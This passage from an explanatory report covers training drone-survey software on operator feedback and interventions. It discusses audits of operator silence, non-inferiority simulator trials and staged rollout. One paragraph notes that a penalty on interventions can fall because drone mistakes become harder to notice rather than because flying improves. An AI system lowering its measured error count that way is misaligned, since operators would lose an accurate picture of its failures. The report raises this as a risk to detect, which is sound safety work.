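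The result holds only under demanding conditions. The designers must already have given the system the right rewards. The system must be able to reach every situation from every other and keep trying every action, so interruptions must be infrequent enough for it to learn what happens without them. A crashed drone can't return to the situation before the crash, so a real survey meets these conditions only roughly. The result also assumes unlimited experience.

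This differs from RLIF, which learns only from interventions, because the two make different assumptions about the reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and that interruptions have nothing to do with the quality of the robot's work. Luo and colleagues start without a reward and assume that people intervene because the robot is doing badly. Both situations occur in a drone survey. The drone should learn from being halted for flying too close to a power line, but not from being halted because of a helicopter.

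The software therefore needs the reason for each halt. Often it can infer the reason from the records, for example if the operator halted all four drones at once or air traffic control had just closed the area. Otherwise the operator could choose between "drone's fault" and "other reason" after landing. Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting every interrupted flight is likely to introduce a bias of its own. It would remove the spirals with the most visible failures but leave the strips whose failures nobody noticed.

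A penalty for interventions also becomes risky when operators miss many mistakes. Operators intervene less when the drones fly better, but also when the drones' mistakes become harder to notice, and the penalty falls in both cases. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), makes a related point about judging robots by how rarely people intervene: fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe. A company should therefore train and judge its drones on how well they fly as well as on how rarely operators intervene.

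### Random audits and a "not seen" label

The most direct way to find out what silence meant is to check some of it. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap judgements based on a partial view with expensive ones based on a full view. For the survey, the company could pick flights at random after landing and have someone review all of the data, including flights in which the operator did nothing. The number of failures is then roughly:

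Failures = failures the operator caught + missed failures found in the audit / share of silent flights audited

In the example, the operator caught 3 of the 10 failures with strips. If auditors reviewed half of the silent flights, they would find 3.5 of the 7 missed failures on average, so the company could estimate the total as 3 + 3.5/0.5 = 10 without knowing the catch rate.

The estimate needs enough audits to be useful. With half of the silent flights audited, it would typically be off by about 3 failures. With a tenth audited, it would be off by about 8, too many to compare the two patterns. A company with only 100 flights might have to review most of them, while one with 10,000 could learn a lot from a tenth. The company can also audit a larger share of flights in busy periods, when the operator misses more, as long as it divides the failures found in each period by the share of silent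 flights it audited in that period.

The company has to choose flights at random within each period. If it reviews only flights that ended in an intervention or a complaint, it will learn more about the failures it already knew about and nothing about the rest.

Auditors will miss failures too, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants did, but comparing their findings with the operator's can still help estimate the total. If an auditor finds 6 failures with strips and the operator caught 2 of those, the operator's catch rate is about one third, even if the auditor overlooked several others. Dividing the operator's 3 interventions by one third gives 9 failures, close to the true 10. Each recording should stop before any takeover so that the auditor doesn't know which failures the operator caught. However, if some failures are hard for everyone to see, both people will miss them and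 the catch rate will look too high.

Offline annotators could do the audits, since the recording shows how close a drone came to a power line.

A "not seen" label would prevent some of the errors. TellOnce already does something similar. Its checks can return "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, and the software doesn't count that as compliance. The drone software could mark a stretch of flight as not seen if the drone was off the visible part of the map, or if the operator was busy redrawing another drone's route. It would then not treat the operator's silence as approval or disapproval.

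Suppose the operator watches 90 of the 100 spirals and 30 of the 100 strips, and catches every failure in those flights. Counting only the flights they watched gives 9 failures in 90 spirals and 3 in 30 strips, a failure rate of 10% for both patterns. But this works only if the operator's attention doesn't depend on how the drone is flying. If an alarm draws them to failing drones, they might see the same 3 failures with strips but only 15 uneventful flights, and the failure rate for strips would appear to be 17%. The label also can't show whether an operator with the drone on screen was looking at it, so some silence will still be counted as approval.

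The label and the audits therefore work best together. The software can use the label to drop silence that almost certainly means nothing, and the audits can measure how often a failure occurred during the remaining silence. If the company has no audits yet, it would be safer to learn from the interventions and give silence little or no weight, especially in busy periods. This discards some genuine approval, but that approval would add little because the drones can already fly the routes that nobody objected to.

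## How can a design be tested before operators depend on it?

It would be safer for the drone company to test its feedback questions in a simulator before using them during a real flood, where the first sign of a problem might be a drone hitting a power line. A single experiment could test both requirements, that the questions don't harm the mission and that operators answer them carefully.

Suppose the proposed scheme holds each question until no drone needs help, then shows a silent marker that the operator can open or ignore. Each operator flies six simulated surveys, one at low and one at high workload under each of these conditions:

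- The software asks no feedback questions.
- It asks questions at fixed intervals, whatever the drones are doing.
- It asks questions according to the proposed scheme.

A test could create high workload with gusts, radio calls and low batteries. The proposed questioning scheme and the one it is compared with should draw on the same pool of comparisons and ask about equally often. Otherwise, the proposed scheme might do less harm just because it asks less.

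Operators would remember where a drone drifted if they flew the same map twice, so the company needs six maps of similar difficulty. Operators also improve with practice and tire over time, so the order of conditions should vary between them. Six orders are enough for each condition to appear in every position equally often and to follow every other condition equally often. If the company also rotates the maps in six ways, it needs 36 operators to cover every combination of order and rotation.

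### Why include surveys without questions?

The surveys without questions are needed even though they produce no feedback, because without them the company could learn only which kind of questioning does less harm. If questions at fixed intervals delayed operators' responses to alarms by five seconds and the proposed scheme delayed them by three, the scheme would look like an improvement, even though operators would respond faster with no questions at all.

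The comparison should be repeated each time the software changes. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes how medical standards can slip when each new treatment has to be only nearly as good as the last. Similarly, if each software update is allowed to add up to 1.5 seconds to the previous version's delay, four updates could add 6 seconds without failing a test. The company should therefore compare each version with a baseline in which operators are asked no questions.

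The high-workload surveys are just as important. O'Donnell and Eggemeier's handbook chapter, *Workload Assessment Methodology*, divides workload into three regions. At low to moderate workload, people maintain their performance by working harder as demands increase. At higher workload, performance gets worse, and at extreme workload it is so poor and variable that small differences are hard to detect. People with nothing else to do stay in the first region, so testing a question only on them could miss serious harm it would cause in the second. The high-workload surveys should therefore be hard but manageable.

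Even then, the test might be unable to detect harm. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, lists this and having too few participants among the reasons to interpret a null result cautiously. The questions at fixed intervals are a partial check. If even they have no measured effect during gusts, the company could try something deliberately disruptive, such as a question that covers the map for 30 seconds. If that has no measured effect either, the measures are probably too crude.

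### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mission outcome | Area covered, gaps, time and battery used | Overall harm to the survey |
| Missed critical events | Share of serious problems the operator never dealt with | Lapses that an average hides |
| Response time to alarms | Seconds from the alarm to the first correct action | Short delays that didn't matter this time |
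| Workload | NASA-TLX after each survey | Extra effort that kept performance steady |
| Agreement with careful judgements | Same comparisons the next day, with no time limit | Careless or biased answers |
| Non-response | Share of questions unanswered at each workload level | Gaps in what the system learns about busy periods |
| Performance of the trained system | Routes planned on new maps, using each condition's answers | Whether errors in the answers matter |

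These measurements shouldn't become extra interruptions. O'Donnell and Eggemeier's five criteria for choosing a workload measure are its intrusiveness, its sensitivity, whether it shows which mental resource is overloaded, how practical it is, and whether operators will cooperate. In *Quantifying and Predicting Human Performance for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a paper on Australian defence research, Ma-Wyatt, Fidock and Abbass reject methods that freeze the simulation, which would rule out SAGAT. Asking for workload ratings during the survey would also add questions to the condition that is meant to have none. Routine radio calls are a better way to measure spare capacity, since answering them is already part of the job.

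Agreement figures should be interpreted carefully because operators don't always agree with themselves. If a careful answer is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, two careful answers to the same question will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A hurried answer that is right 70% of the time will agree with a careful one 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. The company should therefore ask some of the careful questions twice, measure how often the two answers agree, and compare the hurried answers with that rate instead of with 100%.

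High agreement could also mean that operators answered only the easy questions. To check, the company can train two reward models for each condition, one on all of its answers and one on a sample that is the same size for every condition. Comparing the first set of models across conditions includes the effect of missing answers, while comparing the second set mainly shows differences in answer quality. Even with dozens of operators, the company would have only a few models to compare. Retraining them on different random samples of the operators would show how much the results depend on who took part.

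### Showing that the mission is unharmed

Suppose operators respond to alarms 0.4 seconds later on average with the proposed scheme than without questions. The difference varies from one operator to another, with a standard deviation (SD) of 3 seconds. The conclusion depends on how many operators took part:

| Operators | 95% confidence interval for the average delay | Significant difference? | Can the company rule out a delay of 1.5 s or more? |
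|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1.9 to 2.7 s | No | No |
| 36 | −0.6 to 1.4 s | No | Yes |
| 400 | 0.1 to 0.7 s | Yes | Yes |

With nine operators, the company could truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the data are compatible with a delay of 2.7 seconds. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that such a result means only that there is no strong evidence of a difference. With 400 operators, the difference is significant but too small to matter by the company's standard.

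A non-inferiority test is more useful because it checks whether any loss is small enough to accept. The company sets a margin, the smallest loss that it would consider unacceptable. The scheme passes only if the data reject the assumption that the true loss is at least that large, which means that the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss has to be below the margin. A scheme with an unacceptable loss then has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

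The margin should depend on what a delay would do. A drone drifting at 2 metres a second travels 3 metres in 1.5 seconds, which may be acceptable if alarms sound 20 metres from a power line but not if they sound at 5. The company should record the margin and its reasons for choosing it before the experiment. Axelsson warns that researchers often present inconclusive non-inferiority trials as favourable, and a company that has already built the software would be tempted to do the same.

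### How many operators?

If the questions truly do no harm, the number of operators needed for an 80% chance of passing is about:

n = 7.84 × (SD of paired differences / margin)²

Each paired difference is an operator's result with the scheme minus the same operator's result without questions. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% risk of passing a harmful scheme and 0.84 to the 80% chance of passing a harmless one.

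A margin of half an SD requires about 32 operators (7.84 × 4), and a margin of a fifth of an SD requires about 196 (7.84 × 25). Exact calculations give 34 and 199. They usually give slightly higher numbers than such approximations, as *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) shows for similar tests.

Comparing operators with themselves helps most when those who do well in one condition also do well in the other. Lakens gives the relation, in which r is the correlation between an operator's two results:

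SD of paired differences = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

The drone company could take realistic values from *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019), in which 30 university volunteers supervised six simulated aircraft on reconnaissance and strike tasks. The success rate averaged 88.4% (SD 5.6 percentage points) with a conventional display and 90.4% (SD 5.7 points) with one that highlighted urgent aircraft. With those SDs and a margin of 2 points, the company would need about 63 operators if r were 0.5, but 26 if it were 0.8.

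Even a 2-point margin may be too wide. Lim and colleagues counted a 2-point rise as an improvement, so dismissing a 2-point fall as trivial would be inconsistent. Halving the margin to 1 point would require four times as many operators.

The number of operators needed also rises if the questions do a little harm. If the true loss is half the margin, the gap between them is half what it would be with no loss, so the experiment again needs four times as many operators. Assuming a benefit lowers the number. The protocol for *The antihypertensive efficacy of a quadruple single-pill combination in patients with resistant hypertension* used a margin of 2.5 mmHg and needed only 16 people in each of two groups, before allowing for dropouts, because it assumed the new treatment was 5 mmHg better. If the treatments were equally good, the same formula would require about 141 people per group. A company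 that expects its questions to improve today's mission could make its experiment far too small in the same way.

The scheme must also pass a second test, of answer quality. If a good scheme has an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it has a 64% chance of passing both. Raising each chance to 90%, a common recommendation according to Axelsson, gives it an 81% chance of passing both. This increases the 7.84 to 10.5, so a margin of half an SD requires about 42 operators instead of 32.

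Operators who ignore the questions can make a scheme look harmless, because their surveys are much the same with and without it. Axelsson describes the same problem in medicine, where poor delivery of a treatment makes its effects harder to distinguish from those of another treatment. The main analysis should still include these operators, since leaving them out might remove those who were busiest. But if few operators answered, the company has shown only that the scheme is harmless when most operators ignore the questions.

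### Planting rare failures

The company can learn little from the averages of 36 operators about a failure that follows one question in several thousand. It can learn more by planting problems, such as a drone that begins to drift a second after the operator opens a question. The same problem should begin at a similar moment in the surveys without questions.

Suppose the 36 operators each face five planted problems, each while a question is open, and deal with all 180. If the events are independent, the company can be 95% confident that operators would miss fewer than about 1 in 60 such problems. If a serious problem coincides with only 1 in 200 questions during a real survey, fewer than about 1 question in 12,000 would lead to a miss. Without planted problems, the company would need about 36,000 questions in a row without a miss to establish the same limit.

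This estimate depends on how often problems coincide with questions in real operation, which the simulator can't show. Five problems from one operator also provide less information than five from different people. Operators who keep encountering failures will start to expect them, so some surveys should have only one failure, after a long quiet period.

Testers should also plant problems on parts of the map that the operator isn't using. Ma-Wyatt and colleagues had people search a simulated landscape for UN food bags while supervising or driving a robotic vehicle. Participants found more bags along the vehicle's path, where they would naturally look, than away from it. A test that only includes problems where the operator is already looking will miss the situations in which a feedback question is most likely to distract.

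### Choosing a simulator

Three existing simulators cover different parts of the problem:

| Simulator | What people do | What it can test best | What the company would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATB-II | Four aviation-like jobs at once | The harm from an interruption at a controlled workload | Feedback questions and behaviour to judge |
| RESCHU | Supervise several unmanned vehicles | Missed problems and delays across a fleet | Feedback questions and a system that learns |
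| CREW | Give feedback to a learning agent | The quality of the feedback and what the agent learns | A demanding main job |

In NASA's MATB-II simulator, a script starts each event at a set time, so every participant can face the same workload. The example settings in *Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance and Workload Research* (Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011) allow 15 seconds to respond to a light and 30 seconds to rate workload. The software logs when a participant doesn't give a workload rating, and a company would want to log unanswered feedback questions in the same way.

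*The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) compares the versions of this simulator. OpenMATB is probably the easiest to adapt, because its licence lets researchers modify and share the code. The Army's version can automate each job at a chosen level of performance. Researchers could ask participants to compare two recordings of the automation managing fuel, one made with it set to score 75 out of 100 and the other with it set to 50, and would already know which performance was better.

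MIT's RESCHU is closer to the survey. One person supervises air, land and sea vehicles with different capabilities. Lim and colleagues describe a US Naval Research Laboratory experiment in which each operator directed five simulated aircraft delivering cargo around danger areas. The US Naval Postgraduate School based a tablet interface on RESCHU's code, and researchers used the interface in F-18 simulators to study its effect on flying. That study is a useful precedent for testing an extra task on people who already have a demanding one.

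*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) describes a platform that already collects reward feedback. People can press good or bad, give a continuous score with the mouse, or take control, while the software records synchronized data on their gaze, pupils, heart and brain activity. The platform uses the same games as the GUIDE experiment, but researchers can add others. One example turns hide-and-seek into a search-and-rescue task. The researchers tested 50 people within a week, but none of them had another task to do at the same time. CREW can also simulate human feedback, but Zhang and colleagues recommend using this only for debugging.

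Professionals may respond differently from the students who usually take part in simulator studies. The tank planners in the earlier experiment learned to recover from interruptions within three sessions, so a study of beginners could exaggerate the harm. Professionals may also ignore more questions, because they are used to putting the mission first, and they may judge search patterns by standards that students don't know. The simpler simulators are useful for rejecting bad designs cheaply, but the final test should use trained drone operators and the company's own control software, after enough practice for their performance to settle.

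If the company has only a dozen operators, each could fly several surveys in every condition. That would reduce the random variation in each operator's average, but it wouldn't show how operators outside the group would respond.

### From the simulator to live surveys

A scheme that passes could enter service in stages:

1. Record without learning. The software notes when it would have asked a question but shows nothing. The company checks how often an alarm followed within the next 30 seconds, when the operator might still have been answering or returning to the drones.
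2. Learn offline. Operators answer questions after landing, and the company trains a reward model on those answers and on recorded interventions. It tests the resulting routes in a simulator, while the real drones keep their existing planner.
3. Ask live questions under a limit. The software might start with two an hour and only at low workload. On some shifts, chosen at random, it asks nothing, so that the comparison without questions continues.
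4. Raise the limit gradually. The company allows more questions, or questions at higher workload, only after the current level has passed a planned review.

In the third stage, the drones still shouldn't learn directly from live answers. The company can test each new reward model offline first and use random audits to look for failures that the operators missed.

The stopping rule should be simple enough to apply during a shift. For example, the software could stop showing questions across the fleet if an operator misses a critical event while a question is open or within 30 seconds of answering it. Questions would resume only after an investigation. Some stops would be false alarms, but these would only delay learning. Operators should also be able to turn the questions off without giving a reason.

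Allowing more questions needs stricter evidence than stopping. If the company checked the results every week and raised the limit the first time they looked good, a harmful scheme would have many chances to pass by luck. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* warns that repeated analyses can raise the rate of false positives. The company should set the review dates in advance and make each test strict enough to account for the repeated testing.

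Even a cautious start provides evidence fairly quickly. Four operators who each supervise drones for 40 hours a week would receive 320 questions a week at two an hour. If they received 3,000 questions without a serious failure, which would take about nine and a half weeks, the company could be 95% confident that the serious failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 questions under those conditions. This evidence wouldn't cover high workload, when the software didn't ask questions.
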